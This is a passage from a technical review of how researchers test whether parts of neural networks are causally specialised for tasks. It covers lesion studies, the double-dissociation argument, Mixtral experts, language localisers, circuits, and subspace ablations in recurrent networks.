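Dixit and colleagues measured neurons' contributions to ten tasks by training networks to recognise handwritten digits and treating each digit as a task. For the main comparison, they trained thirty networks with 200 hidden neurons each. Ten had a penalty on the absolute size of their weights (L1 regularisation), ten had a penalty on the squares of their weights (L2 regularisation), and ten had no penalty. All the networks reached over 90% accuracy. They then estimated every hidden neuron's Shapley value, both for overall accuracy and for each digit.

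In the regularised networks, removing the top 40 neurons brought accuracy down to chance, most clearly under L1, while removing the other 160 made no difference. The unregularised networks still scored 50% without their top 40 neurons and got slightly worse without the bottom 160.

To put a number on this, Dixit and colleagues defined an *index of distributed computation*. If cᵢ is the contribution of neuron i and N is the number of neurons,

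pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σⱼ cⱼ²

D = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log N

D is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one neuron contributes. If 40 of 200 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, D would be log 40 / log 200, or about 0.70. In the experiments, D fell as the networks got larger, and it fell further with regularisation. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for 1, which is little more than a straight line.

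A low D means that a few neurons contribute most to the network's performance, but those neurons may contribute to all of its tasks. In a network of 100 hidden neurons, L1 regularisation concentrated contributions in hubs that helped with many digits, like component U, rather than giving each digit its own neurons. Without regularisation, contributions were spread more evenly, yet some neurons improved performance on certain digits and worsened it on others.

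### The argument from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists had met the same distinction in the brain. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the argument to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed damage to the temporal lobes. Such damage impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. One can ask whether this ability depends on the temporal lobes alone, and also whether the temporal lobes do anything else. Finding that touch is unimpaired seems to answer the second question, but touch might simply be the more robust ability. Teuber therefore wanted a second lesion, somewhere else, with the opposite result. With components V and W, the argument goes as follows:

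1. Ablating V harms task A, so A depends on V.
2. Ablating V spares task B. Either B doesn't depend on V, or B is so easy that it survives damage of this kind.
3. Ablating W harms B, so B is not immune to damage.
4. Ablating W spares A, so A is not simply the more fragile task.

The best explanation seems to be that A needs something in V that B does not, and B needs something in W that A does not.

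The argument also assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as before, which Davies calls the subtractivity assumption. Self-repair in language models violates it. If backup heads take over task B when V is removed, B appears independent of V even though it normally depends on V. Neuropsychologists must also assume that their two patients had similarly organised minds before their injuries, but network researchers can avoid that assumption by lesioning two copies of the same network.

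A single dissociation is weak evidence of specialisation because one task may demand more of the damaged part than the other. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare it to a damaged knee that allows someone to walk but not to run, even though walking also depends on the knee.

Even two opposite dissociations can come from a single shared resource if one lesion is more severe than the other. If A withstands mild damage and then collapses, while B declines steadily, a mild lesion might lower performance by 0.05 on A and 0.25 on B, and a severe one by 0.80 on A and 0.60 on B. The index changes sign, from −0.67 to 0.14, but the severe lesion is worse for both tasks. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice pointed out this problem and showed how to avoid it by comparing the two lesions on each task separately. One lesion must do more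 harm to A and the other more harm to B. V and W pass this test, since V lowers performance on A more than W does (0.30 against 0.02), and W lowers performance on B more than V does by the same margin.

That rules out a single resource only if losing more of it never improves performance on either task. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) recommend a stronger pattern called a *reversed association*, in which the two scores move together across some comparisons and in opposite directions across others. The table contains one, since both losses rise from Z to U, while from V to W one rises and the other falls. This could not happen if both losses depended only on the amount of one resource, and each either only rose or only fell as that amount increased. At least two processes must be involved, though they may still share most of their parts.

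Patients with opposite impairments have changed theories of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not remember new events. This fitted the dominant model of the 1960s, in which memories pass through a short-term store on their way to a long-term one. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. If memories could reach the long-term store only through the short-term one, KF's long-term learning should have failed as well.

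### Double dissociations without separate modules

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut published a simulation suggesting that two tasks can show a double dissociation without having separate modules. He started from two patients with opposite reading problems. Bullinaria (2005) reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that one read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, and the other read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Plaut's network had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings, and every word used two pathways. Connections leading forward from the letters produced a first approximation of the word's meaning, and a loop through a set of "clean-up" units then refined it.

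Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the next layer severely impaired the network's performance on abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired performance on concrete words more than on abstract ones. This happened because the network coded concrete words with more features of meaning. During training, the loop between the meaning and clean-up units therefore came to support concrete words more strongly, while abstract words relied more on the forward connections.

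The double dissociation in this network revealed causal specialisation but not separate modules. Each pathway contributed more to one kind of word, abstract or concrete, than to the other, but no part of the network dealt with only one kind. Bullinaria thinks much of the dispute is about terminology and would prefer modellers to avoid the word "module".

Separate wiring doesn't guarantee specialisation either. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how densely two parts of a network were connected to each other and compared three measures of functional specialisation. It reports that all three rose as the parts became more separate, but that only extreme separation produced strong specialisation. A network could score as high as 0.35 on Q, a standard measure of modular wiring, and still show almost no specialisation.

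Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set or the other at random. Damage among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. The average difference between the two sets is stronger evidence about the network's organisation than those exceptions, because some of the 100 randomly damaged copies are likely to show the reverse pattern by chance.

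Juola and Plunkett (1998) focus on such exceptions in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They trained a network with a single hidden layer to produce English plurals and past tenses, then lesioned it 1,065 times, removing a random 3% of its connections each time. For each type of word, the scores formed a skewed bell curve. Because the scores for different types were only partly correlated, some lesions spared regular verbs and damaged irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett argue that two opposite cases from the tails would look like a double dissociation, even though every lesion was equally severe and the network had only one route from input to output. They suggest that the same could happen with a grouping as arbitrary as "words with even parity".

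Some features of the experiment made extreme results more likely. Juola and Plunkett deliberately lesioned the network at the stage of training when it performed worst on the full vocabulary, so many words were probably close to failing already. The intact network also got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each of those 20 was worth five percentage points of its normal score.

A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies describes, largely avoids both problems. The intact network scored at least 96% on every type of word, and the comparison between regular and irregular verbs included 122 irregular ones. Plunkett and Bandelow made 13,720 lesions, each removing 1% of the connections. They counted a type of word as spared if it kept at least 95% of its normal score and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. Of these lesions, 126 spared regular verbs and impaired irregular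 ones, and one did the reverse.

### How much a double dissociation is worth

Bullinaria objects that small networks give misleading results in such simulations. If one connection supplies more than the whole net input to an output unit, removing it can reverse that unit's response, so the connection acts almost as a module. Many connections were this influential in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in one with 100. Bullinaria had earlier found, with Nick Chater, that apparent double dissociations became single ones as networks grew. In the larger networks, damage impaired performance on regular words less than on irregular ones, because consistent examples reinforce each other in training.

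Practice can reverse that advantage. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mostly affected the regular items and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Bullinaria obtained a crossed double dissociation in a fully distributed network by carefully choosing the amount of damage and comparing the removal of hidden units with the removal of connections. A crossed double dissociation is therefore possible without modules, but this one required a delicate balance of frequency and regularity.

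Davies defends double dissociation on other grounds. It was never supposed to be proof, and like any other evidence it can favour one theory without excluding the rest. Let T₁ be the theory that both tasks use one route, T₂ the theory that they use two, and DD the observed double dissociation. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The first ratio on the right measures how far the evidence shifts the odds. From Plunkett and Bandelow's counts, the chance that two randomly lesioned copies of a one-route network form a double dissociation is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. Davies suggests estimating the corresponding probability for two routes by damaging a two-route network in the same random way. If that produced a double dissociation once in 10,000 pairs, observing one would multiply the odds in favour of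 two routes by about 75, though other evidence could still make the one-route theory more probable overall.

This reply works if the researcher picked the two lesions before seeing their effects, but not if the researcher searched for them. Plunkett and Bandelow's 13,720 lesions include 126 pairs that meet the standard, so anyone searching that one-route network for double dissociations would have found many. Juola and Plunkett have a similar worry about medical journals, which publish reports of unusual patients and pass over typical ones. In a network, researchers can easily address this problem by reporting the results of every lesion and retesting the chosen ones on new items. Chater sides with the critics but reaches a conclusion close to Davies's, that no general rule lets us infer cognitive structure from double dissociations and each case has to be judged on its merits.

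### How to divide the tasks

Whether a component counts as specialised also depends on how the tasks are defined. Suppose removing a neuron lowers performance by 0.30 on the digit 4, 0.30 on the digit 9 and 0.01 on every other digit. Its index is 0 if the tasks are recognising 4 and recognising 9, 0.94 if they are recognising 4 or 9 and recognising 0 or 1, and 0 if they are recognising even digits and recognising odd ones. Such a neuron is plausible, because Dixit and colleagues found that visually similar digits, such as 4 and 9, depended on many of the same neurons.

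A label such as "language" or "arithmetic" can hide this problem, because an experiment tests only particular examples. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with a given type of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A classifier judged the answers. The search used two tasks, one involving Cinderella and the other a sandwich, and often found some of the same heads on both. Yet only one of the 18 lesions (removals of a set of heads) compared across the tasks produced the intended impairment on both. Removing only the shared heads never produced it on either. Testing on one task alone would have made the role of most of these sets of heads seem more general than it is.

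Some pairs of tasks cannot doubly dissociate. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested whether damage could separate comprehension from production in language models, as brain damage can separate reading from writing. A model passed the comprehension test if it scored the right word above one alternative, and the production test if it scored the right word above every other word in the vocabulary. A model that passes the production test must therefore pass the comprehension test, so no lesion can spare production while impairing comprehension.

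Saldaña Ulloa could not fix the comparison by changing the index, and withdrew the measure. A few lesions did so much more damage than the rest that, after the usual rescaling, the index mostly reflected whichever loss was larger. Using ranks instead solved this but capped the index at a value that random results could also reach. Both tests also depended on the probability of the correct word, so their scores rose and fell together whether or not the underlying abilities were linked.

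### Random lesions as a control

Removing any large enough part of a network will harm something, so researchers compare removing a chosen part with removing random parts of the same size. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) did this with Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model. Removing 3.8 million weights that help determine which tokens attention heads attend to cut the average length of the model's answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while removing equally many weights at random left it at 27.3.

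The control rules out the possibility that any lesion of that size would have had the same effect. It does not establish specialisation, because lesioning an unspecialised hub like U would also do far more harm than lesioning a random component. To test for specialisation, the experimenter should use random lesions that cause about as much total damage as the chosen one, and compare how the damage is divided between tasks.

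*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) scored neurons in language models for their association with seven functions, and the best scores were well above those of randomly chosen neurons. But pruning the neurons selected for knowledge in a Llama model, or for translation in a Mistral model, also significantly affected all the other functions, so those neurons were important for all seven functions rather than specialised for one.

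Whether clusters of neurons appear more important than random sets can also depend on how researchers summarise the comparison. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the neurons of image classifiers into clusters, using either their connection weights or the correlations between their activations. They compared each cluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. More clusters than expected by chance ranked near the top for importance, yet in some networks the average cluster was no more important than a random set. Both results can hold if, for example, half the clusters outrank all 19 of their random sets and the other half rank below all of theirs. Far more clusters then rank at the top than chance would predict, but the average may be ordinary.

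Hod and colleagues also measured *coherence*, the degree to which the neurons in a cluster are associated with the same feature of the input. The clusters were reliably more coherent than random sets of neurons, except when the feature was the class label. If recognising each class counts as a task, the greater coherence did not come from a shared task.

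## Specialised parts in large language models

A large language model adds numbers, names capital cities and makes verbs agree with their subjects, all by predicting the next token. Different parts of the model may contribute to different tasks, and researchers have looked for this specialisation in whole experts, scattered units and *circuits*, which are sets of connected components.

### Experts in Mixtral

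Each of Mixtral 8x7B's 32 layers contains eight experts, and a router sends every token to two of them. Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to compare the experts' contributions to nine tasks in three domains. The arithmetic tasks were adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers. In the language tasks, the model had to identify the language of 15 sentences in each of English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. The only factual knowledge task was naming capital cities.

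They then correlated the experts' contributions across every pair of tasks. In layers 0 to 5, the correlations were high for all pairs, so the same experts mattered for every task. In layers 6 to 31, the correlations stayed high between tasks in the same domain but dropped sharply between domains. For example, arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, while naming capitals hardly used them. Many of the later experts therefore seem to be causally specialised, while the early ones are general.

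One expert in an early layer was by far the most important. Removing it lowered average accuracy across the tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing all seven other experts in its layer made no significant difference. The important expert contributed heavily to every domain, so it is not specialised.

The correlations do not establish what the later experts specialise in. Tasks in the same domain also had similar answers, since the answer was always a number in the three arithmetic tasks and the name of a language in the five language tasks. An expert that helps the model write long strings of digits would therefore look like an arithmetic expert in this experiment. There was only one factual knowledge task, so it could not be compared with another in the same domain.

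Dixit and colleagues also tested whether the experts' arithmetic contributions predicted their importance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the expert that contributed least to arithmetic slightly improved the score, possibly because the router sometimes picks that expert when another would do better. Removing the five lowest contributors lowered the score by 4% on average, and removing the lowest 70 lowered it by 14%. Removing a single high contributor lowered it about as much as removing those 70, and with the top 40 removed, the model solved no problems.

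The ranking carries over to new problems. But these removals measure importance rather than specialisation, because the experts that contribute most to arithmetic probably include the early hub, which every task depends on. Also testing the damaged model on capitals and languages would show whether the removals harmed mathematics in particular.

### What experts in newer models specialise in

Many studies judge an expert's speciality by the tokens the router sends to it. This measures selectivity rather than causal effect, because an expert can receive a token and add almost nothing to the output. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared experts' average routing weights on Hebrew and English text. In a Nemotron model with 128 experts, 18 favoured Hebrew, 16 favoured English and 94 had no clear preference. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts favoured one language or the other.

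It is less clear whether experts also divide up subject matter. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that the same "standing committee" of experts serves every domain, and cites evidence that routing only weakly follows the topics people recognise. Mixtral's early hub looks like a member of such a committee.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, suggest that researchers have looked for the wrong kind of speciality. An expert can affect the prediction only through what it adds to the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Herbst and colleagues therefore considered what an expert adds as well as whether the router selects it, and used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from example texts. They concluded that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Researchers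 would classify that expert as a LaTeX specialist if they studied domains, or as a bracket specialist if they studied tokens.

Mixtral may also be less specialised than newer models. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on single neurons to detect 58 concepts in 12 models. The probes did better on neurons in experts than on neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts, the highest fraction in the comparison, and its neurons separated concepts less cleanly than those of a Qwen model that uses about 6%. However, the method favours experts somewhat, because Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer or expert for each concept, and a model with thousands of experts has far more chances of a good one. The probes also measure only how well concepts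 can be decoded from neurons.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation among the neurons inside experts. They scored each neuron on a set of texts by

I = ‖w‖ × √(Σₜ [p(t) a(t)]²)

where a(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, p(t) is the weight the router gives its expert, and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the neuron's outgoing weights. The score is high when the neuron adds a lot to the residual stream. In six models, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for various kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

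These neurons were unevenly spread over the experts. For a typical domain, 13–23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons exclusive to that domain, and together these experts held 66–83% of those neurons. The router also sent them more of that domain's tokens. This association could arise simply because an expert that receives more medical text has more opportunity to contribute to its processing. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used, the association weakened but remained in all six models.

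An expert can therefore serve several domains while its individual neurons specialise more narrowly. This would explain why some studies find domain preferences in routing and others find no clear boundaries. Prompt format matters as well as domain. Within the same subject or language, multiple-choice questions and open-ended prompts shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Format could therefore account for some of the domain specialisation in Mixtral too. The score also ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes strongly towards wrong answers ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards right ones. Zhou and colleagues did check by ablation that the models rely on a domain's top neurons.

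### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a *localiser*. They scan people who are reading sentences or lists of non-words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every unit of the residual stream after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 such units. For each one, they calculated

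t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes of its activation on sentences and on non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A unit has a high t if it responds reliably more strongly to sentences. The 1% of units with the highest t, about 1,310 in this example, were the model's "language units".

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated these language units in ten of the models and compared the effect with that of ablating three random sets of the same size. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so after losing a random 1% of its units, but it repeated the word "fool" after losing its language units. Ablating language units that made up only 0.125% of a model's units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

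This is good evidence that the selected units are important, but weak evidence that they are specialised for language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such dissociation. A model without its language units can't process a question in words, so it fails at every task posed that way. Removing any component needed to read prompts would have the same effect.

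They also tried two other localisers from neuroscience. One compared hard and easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. The other compared ten stories about people who hold false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs or maps, to find units for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others think. They tested ten models and found evidence of specialised units for reasoning in only three and for theory of mind in only four.

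*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. It compared the effect of ablating the selected units with the effects of ablating random units and the units that were least active during the task. Ablating the selected units did not cause significantly more damage than both controls on any benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating the arithmetic units also harmed theory of mind more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did, on all three benchmarks that tested it. These localisers may be poor at finding the relevant units, so their failure doesn't show that no such units exist.

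### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) started from tasks instead. They compared *formal* linguistic abilities, which are needed to get the form of language right, with *functional* ones, which involve reasoning or knowledge of the world. The five formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing between "he" and "she", and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The five functional tasks included the Mary and John task, keeping track of which object is in which box, and naming capitals.

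For each task, they looked for a circuit in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They represented a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection affected the answer. They kept the connections with the largest effects and gave all the others the values they would have on a corrupted input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". The *faithfulness* of the resulting circuit is

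F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's score, m_C is the circuit's score, and m_∅ is the score when everything is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Depending on the task, this contained between 0.40% and 4.75% of the model's connections on average.

Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for formal language tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. If models had one mechanism for formal language, formal circuits would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with functional ones. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. By comparison, the circuits for naming a country's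 capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43.

Differences in circuit size lower some of these figures. The smallest formal circuit, for gendered pronouns, had 0.40% of connections, and the largest, for naming the category a word belongs to, had 4.75%. Even if the first lay entirely within the second, their overlap would be only about 0.08. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much of one circuit another contains. Large circuits scored well on this measure mainly because of their size, and the formal circuits still did not form a clear group.

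Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, and 69% of the connections common to all tasks ran from one feed-forward layer to another. When Hanna and colleagues left out what all the circuits shared, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap across all pairs of tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. What remained of each circuit was therefore still fairly specific to its task.

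Counting connections gives trivial and crucial ones the same weight. *Cross-task faithfulness* avoids this by running the circuit for one task on another and measuring how much of the model's performance it recovers. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. They found the same cluster when they built circuits from whole components or single units.

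The results suggest that formal tasks draw on a shared pool of mechanisms, some of which can substitute for others. The grouping is real but weak in absolute terms, since a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. The evidence is stronger for specialisation in particular tasks than for specialisation in formal language as a whole.

### Selecting by response and selecting by effect

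AlKhamissi and colleagues report a language network in every model they tested, while Hanna and colleagues find no unified network for formal language. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by their response to sentences and then ablated them, which tests the effect of the whole set. Hanna and colleagues instead selected connections by their estimated effect on a particular answer.

Each method misses things that the other can find. A unit that is equally active on sentences and non-words gets a t-value of zero, even if it is essential for grammar. Hanna and colleagues' method can leave out of the circuit a component that does the same thing for "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", even if the model could not process either phrase without it. The corrupted input is also well-formed English, so the component keeps working normally and has no measured effect on the choice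 between "are" and "is". The localiser is likely to find units needed to process any sentence, while the circuit method finds connections that favour one answer over another, and a model can have both.

Hanna and colleagues offer a more damaging explanation for the language units. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and disturbing them severely impairs the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation is likely to pick out these outliers, and that setting them to zero would cripple the model whether or not they are involved in language.

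The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 scales the numerator and denominator of t equally, so large activations alone don't give a unit a high t. But a unit with unusually large activations would be selected if it also responded consistently more to sentences, and a random 1% of units would include very few such outliers. A better control would be random units with equally large activations.

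Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used the same kind of localiser on seven models, but compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. When they ran the localiser separately on two halves of the sentences for a phenomenon, 63–95% of the selected units were the same. The overlap fell to about 1% when they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". If the localiser were just picking outliers, it would probably have kept selecting the same units. Ablating the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new examples by an average of 7.61 percentage points, ranging from 0.76 in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model. Ablating random units lowered it by an average of 1.68 points.

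This experiment also shows that the disagreement comes only partly from whether units are selected by their response or by their effect. A single contrast between sentences and non-words can yield only one set of language units, even if the model has several. When the same method was applied to 67 contrasts, no unit in any model was in the top 1% for every phenomenon. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and a plural noun, shared 15–23% of their units with each other and 6–8% with other phenomena. Phenomena within some other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, shared hardly any units with each other. With these finer contrasts, selecting by response also suggests several partly separate mechanisms.

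### A larger test by effect

Selecting neurons by their effect can also reveal broad groups. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item was a pair of similar prompts with different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. They used gradients to estimate each feed-forward neuron's effect, and kept the 0.1% with the largest effects on each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

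They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model performed another task:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The table contains double dissociations, most clearly between language and formal reasoning. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the activations to zero or to their average. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This is evidence against the idea that the reasoning domains separate merely because their prompts are about different things.

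Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found clearer groups than Hanna and colleagues did. Their models were much larger, and they compared equal-sized sets of neurons, which avoids the problem with circuits of unequal size. Their tasks within a domain were also more alike. Three of the eight language tasks tested agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these", many of the arithmetic tasks presented the same operations in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template. Some of the overlap within domains may therefore come from near-duplicate tasks.

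Han and colleagues' language neurons also differ in kind from AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units. Ablating the neurons introduced grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while ablating the units left a model unable to follow any question in words. The two prompts in an arithmetic pair are equally readable, as are the two sentences in a grammatical pair, so a neuron that helps the model read them all without affecting which answer it prefers would not appear in any of Han and colleagues' four domains.

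## Whether the specialised part is a neuron, a subspace, a circuit or a set of weights

Whether a search finds specialised parts can depend on what counts as a part. Zhou and colleagues found experts that served several domains but contained more specialised neurons. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues traced ran through all the feed-forward layers, so no layer belonged to a single task, but the connections differed considerably between tasks. In both cases, the smaller parts were more specialised. However, a network can also keep two functions apart without giving either its own neuron, and then looking at smaller parts doesn't help.

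### Two functions spread over two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two numbers: a, which task A needs, and b, which task B needs. It could give each number its own neuron. Instead it uses

n₁ = a − b

n₂ = a + b

and the next layer recovers the two numbers as

output A = (n₁ + n₂)/2

output B = (n₂ − n₁)/2

If we plot the layer's state as a point on a plane, this arrangement is the one-number-per-neuron arrangement rotated by 45 degrees and scaled up to keep the numbers whole. With a = 6 and b = 2, n₁ has an activation of 4 and n₂ has an activation of 8. An experimenter can set either neuron to zero or remove a direction. The number a contributes equally to both neurons, so removing its direction means subtracting 6 from each. The number b contributes −2 to n₁ and 2 to n₂.

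| What is removed | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron n₁ | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron n₂ | 2 | −2 |
| Direction of a | 0 | 2 |
| Direction of b | 6 | 0 |

Removing either neuron throws both outputs off by the same amount, so neither neuron is specialised. Removing the directions gives a perfect double dissociation.

A rotation is enough here because the two directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, and that the next layer reads a as h₁ − h₂ and b as h₂. To remove a without disturbing b, we have to change h₁ alone. To remove b without disturbing a, we have to lower h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation separates the functions cleanly, because rotated axes stay at right angles. We can separate them with slanted axes by computing z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂, setting one of them to zero, and converting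 back to h₁ and h₂.

### Clusters that depend on the activation function

Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another at every time step. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to laboratory animals. They measured how much each unit's activity varied across the conditions of each task. In a network with 256 units, the units formed about 15 clusters based on this measure. Lesions showed that some clusters were causally specialised. One mattered mainly for tasks in which the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and two others mattered mainly for decisions about one of the two kinds of stimulus.

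Yang and colleagues then trained networks with many settings, and the choice of activation function affected the number of clusters most. Most networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, developed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh functions, which level off for large inputs, had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

A cluster may also be specialised for a step that several tasks share. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, lesioning one cluster affected only the tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, it changed the network's dynamics during the response period but not the stimulus period. A search for one cluster per task would have missed this role.

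### A search for specialised subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, returned to the tanh networks to see whether they separate tasks in a way that the study of single units misses. Their method multiplies a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divides the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The blocks z_A and z_B are meant for the two tasks, and z_res holds whatever is left. Saha and colleagues used three families of matrix, each containing the one before:

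- *Permutations* only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- *Orthogonal* matrices rotate the space, keeping all lengths and angles.
- *Invertible* matrices can also stretch and slant it, within a limit on how much more they stretch one direction than another.

The most restricted family of transformations that separates two tasks shows how the network has arranged them. In the examples above, the tasks can be separated by a rotation for neurons n₁ and n₂, but only by a more general invertible matrix for h₁ and h₂.

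To find Q for a recurrent network, Saha and colleagues trained it together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λR

Here y_A and y_B are the correct outputs for the two tasks, L is the error, and R keeps Q within its family. The formula rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't directly penalise z_A for also containing information about task B, so a good score does not guarantee a dissociation.

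The test of dissociation is an ablation. At every time step, the experimenters converted the activations to blocks, set z_A or z_B to zero, converted back, and let the network carry on. They summarised the results in a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

The s terms are the intended losses, meaning the accuracy each task loses when its own block is ablated. The c terms are the collateral losses, meaning the accuracy each task loses when the other task's block is ablated. The index compares the smaller intended loss with the larger collateral loss. If ablating component V lowered accuracy by 0.30 on one task and 0.02 on the other, and ablating component W did the reverse, the score would be 0.28. A score of zero means that the larger collateral loss was at least as large as the smaller intended loss, so the ablations can still have done harm.

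### Results in the recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the same kinds of task. They compared two tasks that have no computation in common. Anti requires a response opposite to a stimulus, and DM1 requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

They first measured each unit's variance on the two tasks, using

(Var_A − Var_B)/(Var_A + Var_B)

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. In the softplus network, 74% of units were beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other, against 30% in the tanh network. This is a measure of selectivity, and the ablations then gave these scores on the double dissociation index:

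| How the network is divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after an invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

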